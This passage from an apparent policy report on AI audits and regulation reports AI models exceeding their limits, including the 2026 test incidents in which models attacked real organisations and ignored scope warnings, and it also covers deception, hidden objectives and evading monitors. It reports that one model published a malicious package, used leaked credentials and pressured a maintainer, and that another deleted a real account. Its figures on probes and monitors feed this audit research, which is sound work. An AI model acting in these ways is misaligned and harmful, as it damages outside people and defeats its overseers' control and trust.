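For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used an existing collection of conversations with four openly available language models. In each conversation, a user asks whether a statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. The probes were not given the instructions.

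Access to just the hidden layer closest to the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Without any hidden layers, going from 100 to 3,000 conversations raised the score by about 0.17, to 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, a probe reached 0.92 with just 100 conversations and 0.98 with 3,000. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Probes using only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on the French company Mistral's model. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for the Mistral model. A regulator that based its access rules on the Gemma results would have given auditors of the Mistral model too little access.

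Extra access therefore helps when the outputs lack information the auditor needs. They provide nearly all of it in the fairness task but almost none in the substitution task. Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, queries and computing resources together for each kind of audit. A company that wants to keep its model's internals secret could then offer a fairness auditor more queries instead, but an auditor who suspects substituted answers should insist on access to the internals.

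Most of the models in these experiments were tiny, and the language-model results cover only one kind of audit. The probes' scores are a lower bound, since a better method might score higher with the same resources. Goyal and colleagues varied access to activations, not to weights or training data, so they did not test Casper and colleagues' point about training the model further.

### Looking for a behaviour nobody has named

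In all three tasks the auditor knew what to look for. Finding a fault is harder when the auditor doesn't know what kind of fault it is. Marks and colleagues studied this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by having teams compete to discover a model's hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, but a team that could only query the model did not.

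Supporters of white-box access can fairly cite this game, but it was a small contest about a single model. The successful team also had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison does not show which made the difference.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, with an AI investigator in place of human teams. They started with a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama and trained each copy to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They taught the behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents that described it, then trained every copy not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This produced 56 models, one for each combination.

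The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned the target and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues counted a run as a success if any guess was right. They ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It did no better when it could write the opening words of the model's reply, have the model write the user's next message, or have the model continue plain text outside the chat format. But the investigator needed help to use these three techniques well. When a helper model wrote many varied prompts for them, success rose to 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0%.

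White-box tools did worse. They helped most on models that had learned from documents and had received the weaker training against confession, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. Steering the model towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could turn up good evidence and still not help, because the investigator neglected it, missed the important parts or did not guess correctly from them.

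Sheshadri and colleagues' result is weaker evidence against interpretability than it looks, because it partly reflects the skill of Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far from the best investigator available in late 2026. Their tool sets also left out the training data, which may be what helped the winning team in the auditing game. Still, the result undermines the idea that a regulator can fix an audit simply by demanding access to the weights. An auditor needs to know how to use it, and on current evidence a better set of questions may help more than access to the weights.

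Anthropic has since used interpretability in a real investigation. In 2026 one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, attacked real computer systems during a test while writing in its reasoning that they were simulated. Anthropic used one tool that turns activations into paragraphs of English and another that measures how strongly an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word. The results were weak evidence that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state or inconsistent with it. Anthropic warned that the first tool can make things up, and gave more weight to results on which both tools agreed. It trusted these tools less than reading the model's reasoning and asking it follow-up questions, because researchers have more experience with those methods.

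### When a passing result misleads

Goyal and colleagues also tested their lie-detection probes on kinds of lies that were not in the training data. In one kind, a model falsely denies knowing the answer to a question after the user mentions a harmful purpose. With all the data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kinds of lies used in training to 0.67 on the new kinds. For one type of lie, probes for two of the models did no better than guessing.

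More resources did not reliably solve this. Once the probe had access to hidden layers, extra conversations made it slightly worse on average at detecting new lies, and for one type of lie, extra access also made detection worse. Goyal and colleagues think the probes had overfitted to the lies they were trained on. A regulator who certified a lie detector at 0.99 would know how well it detects the lies in the test set, but very little about how well it detects others.

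Asking the model questions can also mislead. In their work on the hacking exercises, Järviniemi and colleagues stopped seven models partway through and asked each whether continuing would harm real people. Separately, they let the same models carry on with the task. Six of the seven often went ahead with an attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would do harm. Those six would have scored well on an audit that only asked questions about right and wrong.

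Models may also detect a test and behave better during it than they otherwise would. Theorists have proved that a developer could plant certain flaws in a model and no practical inspection would find them.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

These are all problems with audit quality, and better methods might reduce most of them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a more basic objection in their March 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, arguing that questions about safety are meaningless unless a context is specified. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), a Harvard research centre where Narayanan is an associate, highlighted their point that a model nobody can misuse is about as realistic as a computer nobody can use for bad things.

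Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is most persuasive about misuse. A polite email asking an employee to open the attached invoice could be routine office work or the start of a fraud, depending on the attachment, which the model that wrote the email may never have access to. A criminal can leave out the incriminating details, so the model lacks the information it would need to refuse, and training cannot supply it. They conclude that society cannot delegate such decisions to models, and that trying to fix safety in the model alone is unlikely to achieve much.

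A reply from May 2024, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but rejects their general rule. It argues that acting on the model makes sense in some cases and acting on the system or its setting makes sense in others, and that choosing between them takes skill and care. This claim is more modest than the title suggests. It is about where people should intervene, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is about what the word "safe" can apply to, so somebody could accept both.

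Testing a model is more informative about dangers that vary less with the setting. The danger of fraudulent emails depends almost entirely on the setting. A detailed recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous in nearly any setting, so testing whether the model will provide one is informative wherever people use it. A tendency to ignore the limits of a task falls in between, because it persists from one job to the next, but the damage it does depends on what the model has access to.

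### The cybersecurity-test incidents of 2026

In 2026 several models attacked real organisations during testing. Their testers either believed this was impossible or had failed to make sure it was. Anthropic has described four such incidents from its own capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a secret. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake in the test environment, which an outside partner had built, left the connection open.

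In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all belonging to security firms that scan new packages. One machine leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the firm's live database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to break into its fictional target, then found a real company with a nearly identical name, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account.

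AISI's incident differed in that its testers had allowed internet access on purpose. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to find out what the models can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst of these, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

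Narayanan and Kapoor could cite several comparisons by Anthropic in which changing the same model's surroundings changed the outcome. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the test environment had been cut off from the internet as intended. The instructions also never stated which systems were in scope. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which Opus 4.7 found the real company and added a notice that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which the model took any action against the company fell from 69% to 23%. A firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. Anthropic also found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a model it has released to the public, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

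But Mythos 5 was much less responsive to its surroundings than Opus 4.7. Anthropic replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that it might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without this evidence. Only a direct statement that the computer was on the public internet stopped the original plan, but the model still looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of those replays.

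Reminders about the limits of the task quickly became less effective. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when the reminder had come three steps earlier.

Järviniemi and colleagues found much the same when they replayed AISI's incident. They edited Mythos 5's notes on its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The model continued its attack in every run they observed. When they added a section headed "do not attack", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

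Both organisations then put different models into the same situations, and the differences in behaviour are the most direct evidence that something about the model matters. In replays of the moment when Mythos 5 decided to upload its package, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 every time. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the two newer models in roughly 30%.

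AISI's 100 scenarios produced an even wider spread. The figures below, from Järviniemi and colleagues, show the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
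| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The scenarios were the same for every model, so differences this large must come mainly from the models. A regulator who knew only the deployment context could not predict them. This supports the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, at least for this trait.

The ranking is less secure than it looks. In a replay of a different Anthropic incident, Opus 5 almost never held back, whereas Mythos 5 did so about 38% of the time. Newer models are not always better. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than OpenAI's two earlier models. Astra's results are also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it correctly wrote that the replies it was getting were fabricated. GPT-5.5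 had a clean record, but judging by its reasoning, it held back mostly because of practical obstacles, so it might attack if the attack were easier.

The improvement in the Claude models may mean that the later ones are better aligned (more likely to act as their developers intend) or only that they are better at recognising the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the later models did so much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell which explanation is right. Anthropic's replication has a similar weakness, since the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

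Safeguards outside the model also depend partly on the model's character. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled it. The filters that block actions as they happen did better.

Mythos 5 had been audited before it attacked real systems, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on model audits. In its assessment before release, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour roughly level with Opus 4.8 and better than that of other developers' models, although it noted that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic now accepts that this testing gave no warning of such severe misalignment. Its testers had never set a hacking exercise that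 mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The trait was already in the model, but they needed an exercise like this to see it, and Anthropic added one to its standard tests only after the attacks.

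## Regulating and checking the data

Some researchers would rather start with a model's training data than with its behavior. A developer collects most of this data before the model exists, and an inspector can search it without first guessing how the model will misbehave.

### The case for governing data

In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue that rules aimed at the largest models neglect the role of data in making a model capable. They define data as any information a model processes, in training or in use, which includes both the text a chatbot learned from and a hospital database it searches. They think the danger comes from combining a model with particular data for a particular purpose, not from the model alone. For example, a model with trillions of parameters trained only on Shakespeare might never be able to reason about chemical weapons.

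Part of the evidence Gupta and colleagues give is that small models can beat large ones. They compared UniLSeg, which has 170 million parameters, with Google's PaliGemma, which has 3 billion, about 18 times as many. The test was RefCOCO, a standard benchmark in which a model outlines the object that a phrase describes. The score is the area where the model's outline and the correct one overlap, divided by the area that either covers, averaged over the test and expressed as a percentage. UniLSeg scored 81.7 and PaliGemma 73.4. Gupta and colleagues also cite a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 that was much worse than GPT-3.5 at answering questions, but overtook it after being fine-tuned to use retrieved documents.

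The segmentation result shows that size does not determine capability, but it does not show that data does. UniLSeg is a specialised model with a different design, and either difference could explain the gap. Their figures on image classifiers are less relevant. They argue against thresholds for training compute by reporting that, in under a year, classifiers became more accurate (from 81.8% to 84.4%) while the operations required fell from 17.6 to 10.2 billion. But those are the operations needed to classify one image, not to train the model.

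Narrow vision tasks are also a poor guide to the general-purpose models of 2026. Gupta and colleagues themselves cite research finding that the best dataset size grows in step with model size as training compute increases. For general models, dataset size is not much of an alternative to model size or compute as a measure, because a developer that wants the best results has to increase all three. Narrow tasks are a better guide when the danger is also narrow. A modest model trained on biological sequences might worry a regulator more than a large chatbot, and Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on such data.

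The weakest part of the argument now is its assumption that a model cannot do what its training data does not describe. Gupta and colleagues distinguish retrieval, in which a model repeats information from its data, from derivation, in which it combines information to produce something new. In 2024 they called models' ability to produce new research ideas nascent, but models are now much better at derivation. Removing a weapons manual from the training data still prevents a model from reproducing it, but a model trained on enough chemistry may be able to work out some of the contents.

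### What a data audit involves

Data is practical to audit because an auditor can list it, sample it, search it and trace it to its source. Existing law also covers much of it. Gupta and colleagues point to rules on personal information, classified material and child sexual abuse images, and would extend these rules instead of creating new definitions for models. Poireault (2026) reports in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* that ten leading AI firms promised improvements after Britain's privacy regulator called for evidence.

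The audit begins with an inventory of every dataset, listing its version, size and the training stage at which the developer used it. The hiring tool would need two inventories, one from the developer and one from the retail chain. The auditor then checks each dataset's provenance, meaning who collected it, from where and under what licence, and what they removed from it.

An inventory of training data may be incomplete. In a copyright case, Meta disclosed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material for its AI. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge said this seemed "rather fanciful". A regulator without opposing lawyers checking the list might not have noticed a problem.

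Next, the auditor looks at the data itself. The developer in the compute example trained on 40 trillion tokens. A person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 1.1 million working years to read them all. Gupta and colleagues concede that people cannot review every item in a dataset of this size.

A random sample works well for common properties. With 10,000 documents, an auditor can estimate the share of English text to within about one percentage point. Rare material is much harder to detect. Suppose the 40 trillion tokens form 40 billion documents and one in a million contains something illegal. There would be 40,000 illegal documents, but the auditor would have to sample about 3 million documents for a 95% chance of seeing one. Rare documents matter because models are more likely to memorise unusual and duplicated examples than average ones. Researchers have used ChatGPT to extract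 personal details of dozens of people from its training data.

So the auditor also needs automated searches, using lists of banned websites, keywords or a classifier. These make mistakes too. If a classifier catches 90% of the illegal documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it will flag 36,000 illegal documents and about 40 million harmless ones. Fewer than one in a thousand of the flagged documents would be illegal, and somebody would still have to sort through them.

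### Proving which data the developer used

Searching the listed data is of little use if the developer trained on something else. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the term "proof of training data" for a procedure that lets a developer convince an outsider which data produced a model. A government could repeat the training run for every model, but it would need as much computing power as all the developers combined, and tiny variations in hardware would still produce slightly different weights.

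Choi and colleagues instead propose that the developer hand over a transcript of the training, which consists of the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved along the way. The auditor picks a stretch between two checkpoints, retrains the model from the first checkpoint on the data listed for that stretch, and checks whether the resulting weights are close to those of the second. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so the auditor can check only a few stretches.

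A cheaper test uses the fact that a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on. For any example, the auditor can calculate

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the example

where loss measures how badly the model predicts. On average, Choi and colleagues found, memorisation peaks at the checkpoint immediately after the model trains on an example and then fades. If the developer made up a checkpoint or skipped much of the listed data, the peak is missing or too weak.

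The auditor also has to check that a dishonest developer did not choose initial weights, or an order for the data, so that training on an innocent dataset would produce the weights it wants to explain. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, suggests a statistical test to check that the initial weights are random. Choi and colleagues report that attackers can get round such tests. They propose computing a digital fingerprint of the whole dataset and using it to generate both the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of one document would change the entire order, so the developer could not secretly swap in a different dataset afterwards.

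Choi and colleagues tried this on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and ran the memorisation tests on other models with up to 1 billion parameters. The tests exposed a transcript that joined two separate training runs and another with invented checkpoints. The researchers also secretly added computer code equal to 5% of the data in one stretch of training. The memorisation test missed it, because an auditor cannot test examples that nobody has disclosed. But the weights had moved suspiciously far during that stretch, and retraining confirmed the mismatch.

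The new tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any retraining. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the compute example, that would be roughly 870,000 chip-hours, or $1.7 million at $2 per chip-hour, which a large developer could easily afford.

The method's main weakness is detecting small additions of data. If a developer hides data in half of the training stretches, an auditor who retrains ten at random has a 0.1% chance of missing all the affected ones. If the developer hides it in 1% of them, the chance is 90%. Choi and colleagues accept that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, which may require only a little data. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of that data during training and nobody can list it beforehand. As later training takes a growing share of the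 compute, the method covers less of what shapes a model.

The checks also require the developer's data, code and weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests running the checks on a computing cluster that both sides trust. The auditor would choose what to check from a list of fingerprints and receive the results without seeing the material. All of this is still a research proposal, which Choi and colleagues tested on models hundreds of times smaller than today's largest.

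### What the law requires

Current laws require much less. Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model, including an open-source one, must publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires providers to name large public datasets, describe other sources, identify their web crawlers and explain how they removed illegal content. They must also list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, by amount of content. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

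The Commission left much out of the summary to protect trade secrets. Providers report the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle box covers a ten-thousandfold range, which is too wide to check an estimate of training compute. The mandatory sections also leave out data that a model looks up while in use, though Gupta and colleagues consider it part of the risk. A novelist whose website is not among the listed domains can ask whether the provider scraped it, but the provider does not have to answer.

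The Commission's AI Office checks whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but not whether the provider used any specific work. The summary is therefore a disclosure that nobody has to audit against the data. The Commission can fine providers for breaches, but those whose models came out before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

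High-risk systems such as the hiring tool will face a more demanding rule once that part of the Act takes effect. The vendor will have to use data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the tool's purpose. It will also have to look for biases and correct them. The vendor can check and correct the chain's hiring records, but it has no access to the developer's training text.

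A developer may also struggle to show that the records are representative. McGregor and Hostetler (2023), in *Data-Centric Governance*, describe a "data paradox" in which the developer needs evidence of what a system will encounter before it can safely run the system, but the best evidence comes from running it. They propose turning each legal requirement into a test dataset, keeping it secret from the engineers, and running the test after every change to the system. In one of their hypothetical examples, a company checks that its system ignores sensitive facts about people but overlooks location, which is correlated with them. The system discriminates anyway, and only a test of its outputs would have revealed this.

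California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) counts twelve categories of information, including the types of data, how the developer acquired it, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The law covers models released since 2022, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works, so an illustrator might learn which dataset to check, but not whether it contained a particular drawing.

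Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to overturn the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and compels speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend enforcement during the case. An appeal court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November and had not ruled by the end of the month.

### How well developers have complied

The first European summaries of training content came from small developers. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They scored the five documents on 242 points and combined the scores into two grades, one for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and one for usefulness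 (whether people can find, understand and act on it).

Apertus, a Swiss open model, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. The Phi-4 document answered a question about the use of public data by stating that Microsoft follows all relevant laws on personal information.

More summaries appeared as enforcement began in August. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the same Dublin research group, reports that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template requires this. Most providers that used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, did not state which version they used, so publishers cannot check whether it included their pages.

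By December the AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to lack one. These are some of its grades.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
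| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

A low grade does not prove a breach of the law, because Blankvoort and colleagues count optional fields as if they were mandatory. Some developers also have less to disclose. Bria AI, which received a B+ and an A, trained its image model only on licensed data, and the template requires little information about such data. More importantly, the grades measure the quality of a document and not its truth, so a developer could do well with a detailed but invented list of sources.

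Still, although enforcement clearly led large developers to publish something, what they published is mostly too vague to use. Orr thinks copyright lawsuits are one reason, since a precise list could help the people suing. He also doubts that longer lists would bring accountability, because they show what a developer included but not why. A web crawler may favour older, well-connected English-language sites, and a list of datasets wouldn't show who decided on that or what alternatives they rejected. To find out, an auditor would have to interview staff and read internal records.

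### When harmless-looking data carries a trait

Even a complete and truthful inventory of training data might not reveal what a model will learn from it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a language model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. The second model named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another experiment, a model that gave harmful answers passed on that tendency in the same way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

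The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different origins. Two copies of one model start with the same weights, so training one to imitate any output of the other tends to move its weights toward the other's, which also transfers unrelated traits. The numbers have no hidden meaning that a reader or a classifier could find, so an auditor who searched these lists for prohibited content would pass them.

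For this kind of fault, which model wrote the data matters more than what the data contains. The EU template requires providers to name any model on the market that they used to generate training data, and to give information about their own unreleased ones. This may be one of the template's most useful fields, but the AI Accountability Lab found vague answers there too. Model-written text also spreads across the web without labels, so a developer that scrapes it may not know that a model wrote it, let alone which one.

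Other faults, such as rule-breaking that reinforcement learning happened to reward, may not come from any dataset, so searching the pretraining text would not reveal them.

Defenders of data audits can accept these limits, because they claim only that data narrows the search for faults. Choi and colleagues argue that an auditor who knows the training data can better choose what to test. If a model was trained on a large collection of software exploits, for example, the auditor knows to test its hacking skills thoroughly. Training data may also have helped the winning team in the auditing game. In the hiring case, suppose the chain's records contain 4,000 successful applicants, of whom only 60 were over 55. The auditor would then start with pairs of CVs that test for age bias, although the records don't prove that the tool marks down older people, since few may have applied. The auditor should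 still submit some other pairs in case the fault came from the developer's model.

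## Regulating uses and auditing systems after deployment

Suppose the retail chain's tool gives a warehouse applicant a low score and no recruiter opens her CV. The language model contributed to that result, but so did the vendor's scoring scale and the chain's decision to read only the top six hundred CVs. A rule on use covers all three by placing duties on organisations that use AI for a particular purpose, and an auditor can examine the finished system with its real users and data.

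### The case for regulating use

Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, points out that no single law governs how companies build computers, but a person who commits a crime with a computer is liable for it. Legislators treated the internet in much the same way, leaving the protocols behind websites and email alone and holding people accountable for how they used them. Laws against fraud, unfair trade practices and civil rights violations make no exception for AI, so Perault wants governments to fund enforcement of those laws, for example by training prosecutors. He would add new laws only where there is evidence of a risk.

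Perault also argues that rules on development favour large companies, which can assign dozens of lawyers to compliance when a startup cannot. His essay gives no figures for the burden, so this argument is hard to assess. He works for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and would gain from lighter rules on them, though his point about existing law can be judged without regard to his employer.

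Models are also easy to copy, as deVadoss argued in IEEE Spectrum in February 2026. Once a developer has published a model's weights, thousands of people may hold copies, and regulating the developer can't recover them. A bank that uses one of those copies to decide on loans is much easier to find, and it could lose its licence if it breaks the rules.

An article in Fortune (2026) argues that to certify an AI agent before release, a regulator would have to anticipate every harmful task, every tool and every setting the agent might encounter, including tools not yet invented. The article calls this practically impossible and proposes continuous evaluation in real use instead. This argument will persuade anyone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety depends on context.

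Supporters of use rules do not all want the same policy, though. Perault mostly wants governments to enforce existing law after somebody has done harm, while the EU and New York City impose duties in advance on anyone who uses AI for certain purposes. The hiring tool shows why existing law may not be enough. The rejected applicant can sue for discrimination only if she has some reason to suspect it, and she cannot learn from a rejection email how the tool scored other people, so somebody has to measure the outcomes first.

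### Hidden faults and trivial uses

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that users cannot see the most serious faults. If training has left a model inclined to deceive people, the retail chain is unlikely to discover this and may itself be deceived. It would make little sense for a law to try to stop models from blackmailing their users by placing duties on those users. AISI's hacking scenarios support the objection, since different models behaved very differently in identical situations, and a customer would have had no way of knowing which one it had bought.

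This is a good reason not to rely on use rules for the dangers that Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind, but it is a much weaker argument against a rule on hiring. The chain knows who applied and whom it selected, and the developer knows neither, so the user has the best evidence of discrimination.

Their other objection is that use rules cover too much, and their main example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and larger business users to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could have a "material impact" on a consumer's access to services such as banking, or to opportunities such as employment. The bill defined a decision so broadly that it included small choices leading up to the final one.

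An employer that advertises a job on social media, for instance, relies on an algorithm to choose who sees the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the employer might have had to write an impact assessment for this, and conceivably for asking a chatbot to help draft the job description. Their example is a small business, which they say the bill exempted, but a larger employer would have faced the same question. They fear such paperwork would discourage companies from experimenting with AI or leave every decision about it to senior management.

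The chatbot example is as trivial as they say, but the advertising example is less so. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) cites Lambrecht and Tucker's finding that an advertising system designed to minimise costs showed a job advertisement to fewer women than men. Still, legislators could cover that problem by naming job advertising in the law. HB 1709 instead left employers to guess which of their many uses of software might count. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that legislators in at least a dozen states proposed the same framework.

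The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and democratic processes. Within each area the Act specifies purposes, such as filtering job applications. A system that only performs a narrow procedural task can be exempt from the high-risk rules, but not if it profiles people, so a tool that scores applicants' CVs is still covered.

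None of these duties applies yet, because the July 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027. High-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. While the Act was still a draft, Engler (2022) complained in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* that the EU was focusing too narrowly on general-purpose models and neglecting how organisations deploy high-risk ones. The timetable supports that complaint, because the duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

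Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI decisions in 2024, but its legislature postponed the start date in 2025, before any company had to comply. The best evidence of how audits at the point of use work in practice comes from New York City.

### How a New York bias audit works

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. The auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped develop the tool. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

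The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 women and 300 men apply for a job, and the tool selects 60 of the women and 120 of the men. The selection rates are 30% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

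American employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The tool in the example falls below that threshold, but its ratio would have been exactly 0.8 if it had selected 64 women instead of 60.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. According to the city's guidance, the law does not require any specific action whatever the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. In one worked example in the city's rules, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33 on a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

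The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website. The summary must include the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the selection rates and the impact ratios. It must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown, and when the employer began using the tool. The auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still include that group's numbers and the reason for leaving it out.

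This standard is clear for auditors, since two auditors with the same records should get the same ratio. But the ratio can mislead when there are few applicants. If the tool had considered 20 women and 30 men and selected 6 and 12, the ratio would also be 0.75, but a gap that large would arise by chance about half the time. With 500 applicants, it would arise about 2% of the time. The city doesn't require statistical significance and lets the auditor decide whether there is enough data.

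For tools that give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median for all applicants. This measure doesn't suit the retail chain well, because its recruiter reads only the top 600 of 9,000 CVs. Suppose half the applicants are women, and exactly half of each sex scores above the median. The published ratio would be 1.00. But if the top 600 consisted of 400 men and 200 women, a woman would be half as likely as a man to have her CV read. The audit also wouldn't cover age, which the law leaves out, although the chain's old hiring records gave more reason to worry about age than about sex.

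Missing data can hide a problem too. Suppose the tool selects 68 of the 200 women, which gives a ratio of 0.85, but it also rejected another 30 women who did not state their sex. If the auditor could count them, the selection rate for women would be 68 out of 230 and the ratio would fall to 0.74. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 of the city's bias audits and found that missing data could often conceal a breach of the four-fifths rule. Auditors cannot easily correct for this because the city does not let them infer a person's sex or race from other data.

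### What employers published

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched for the documents that employers were supposed to publish. They spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers, looking through the company's website and its pages on job sites (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*).

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
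|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

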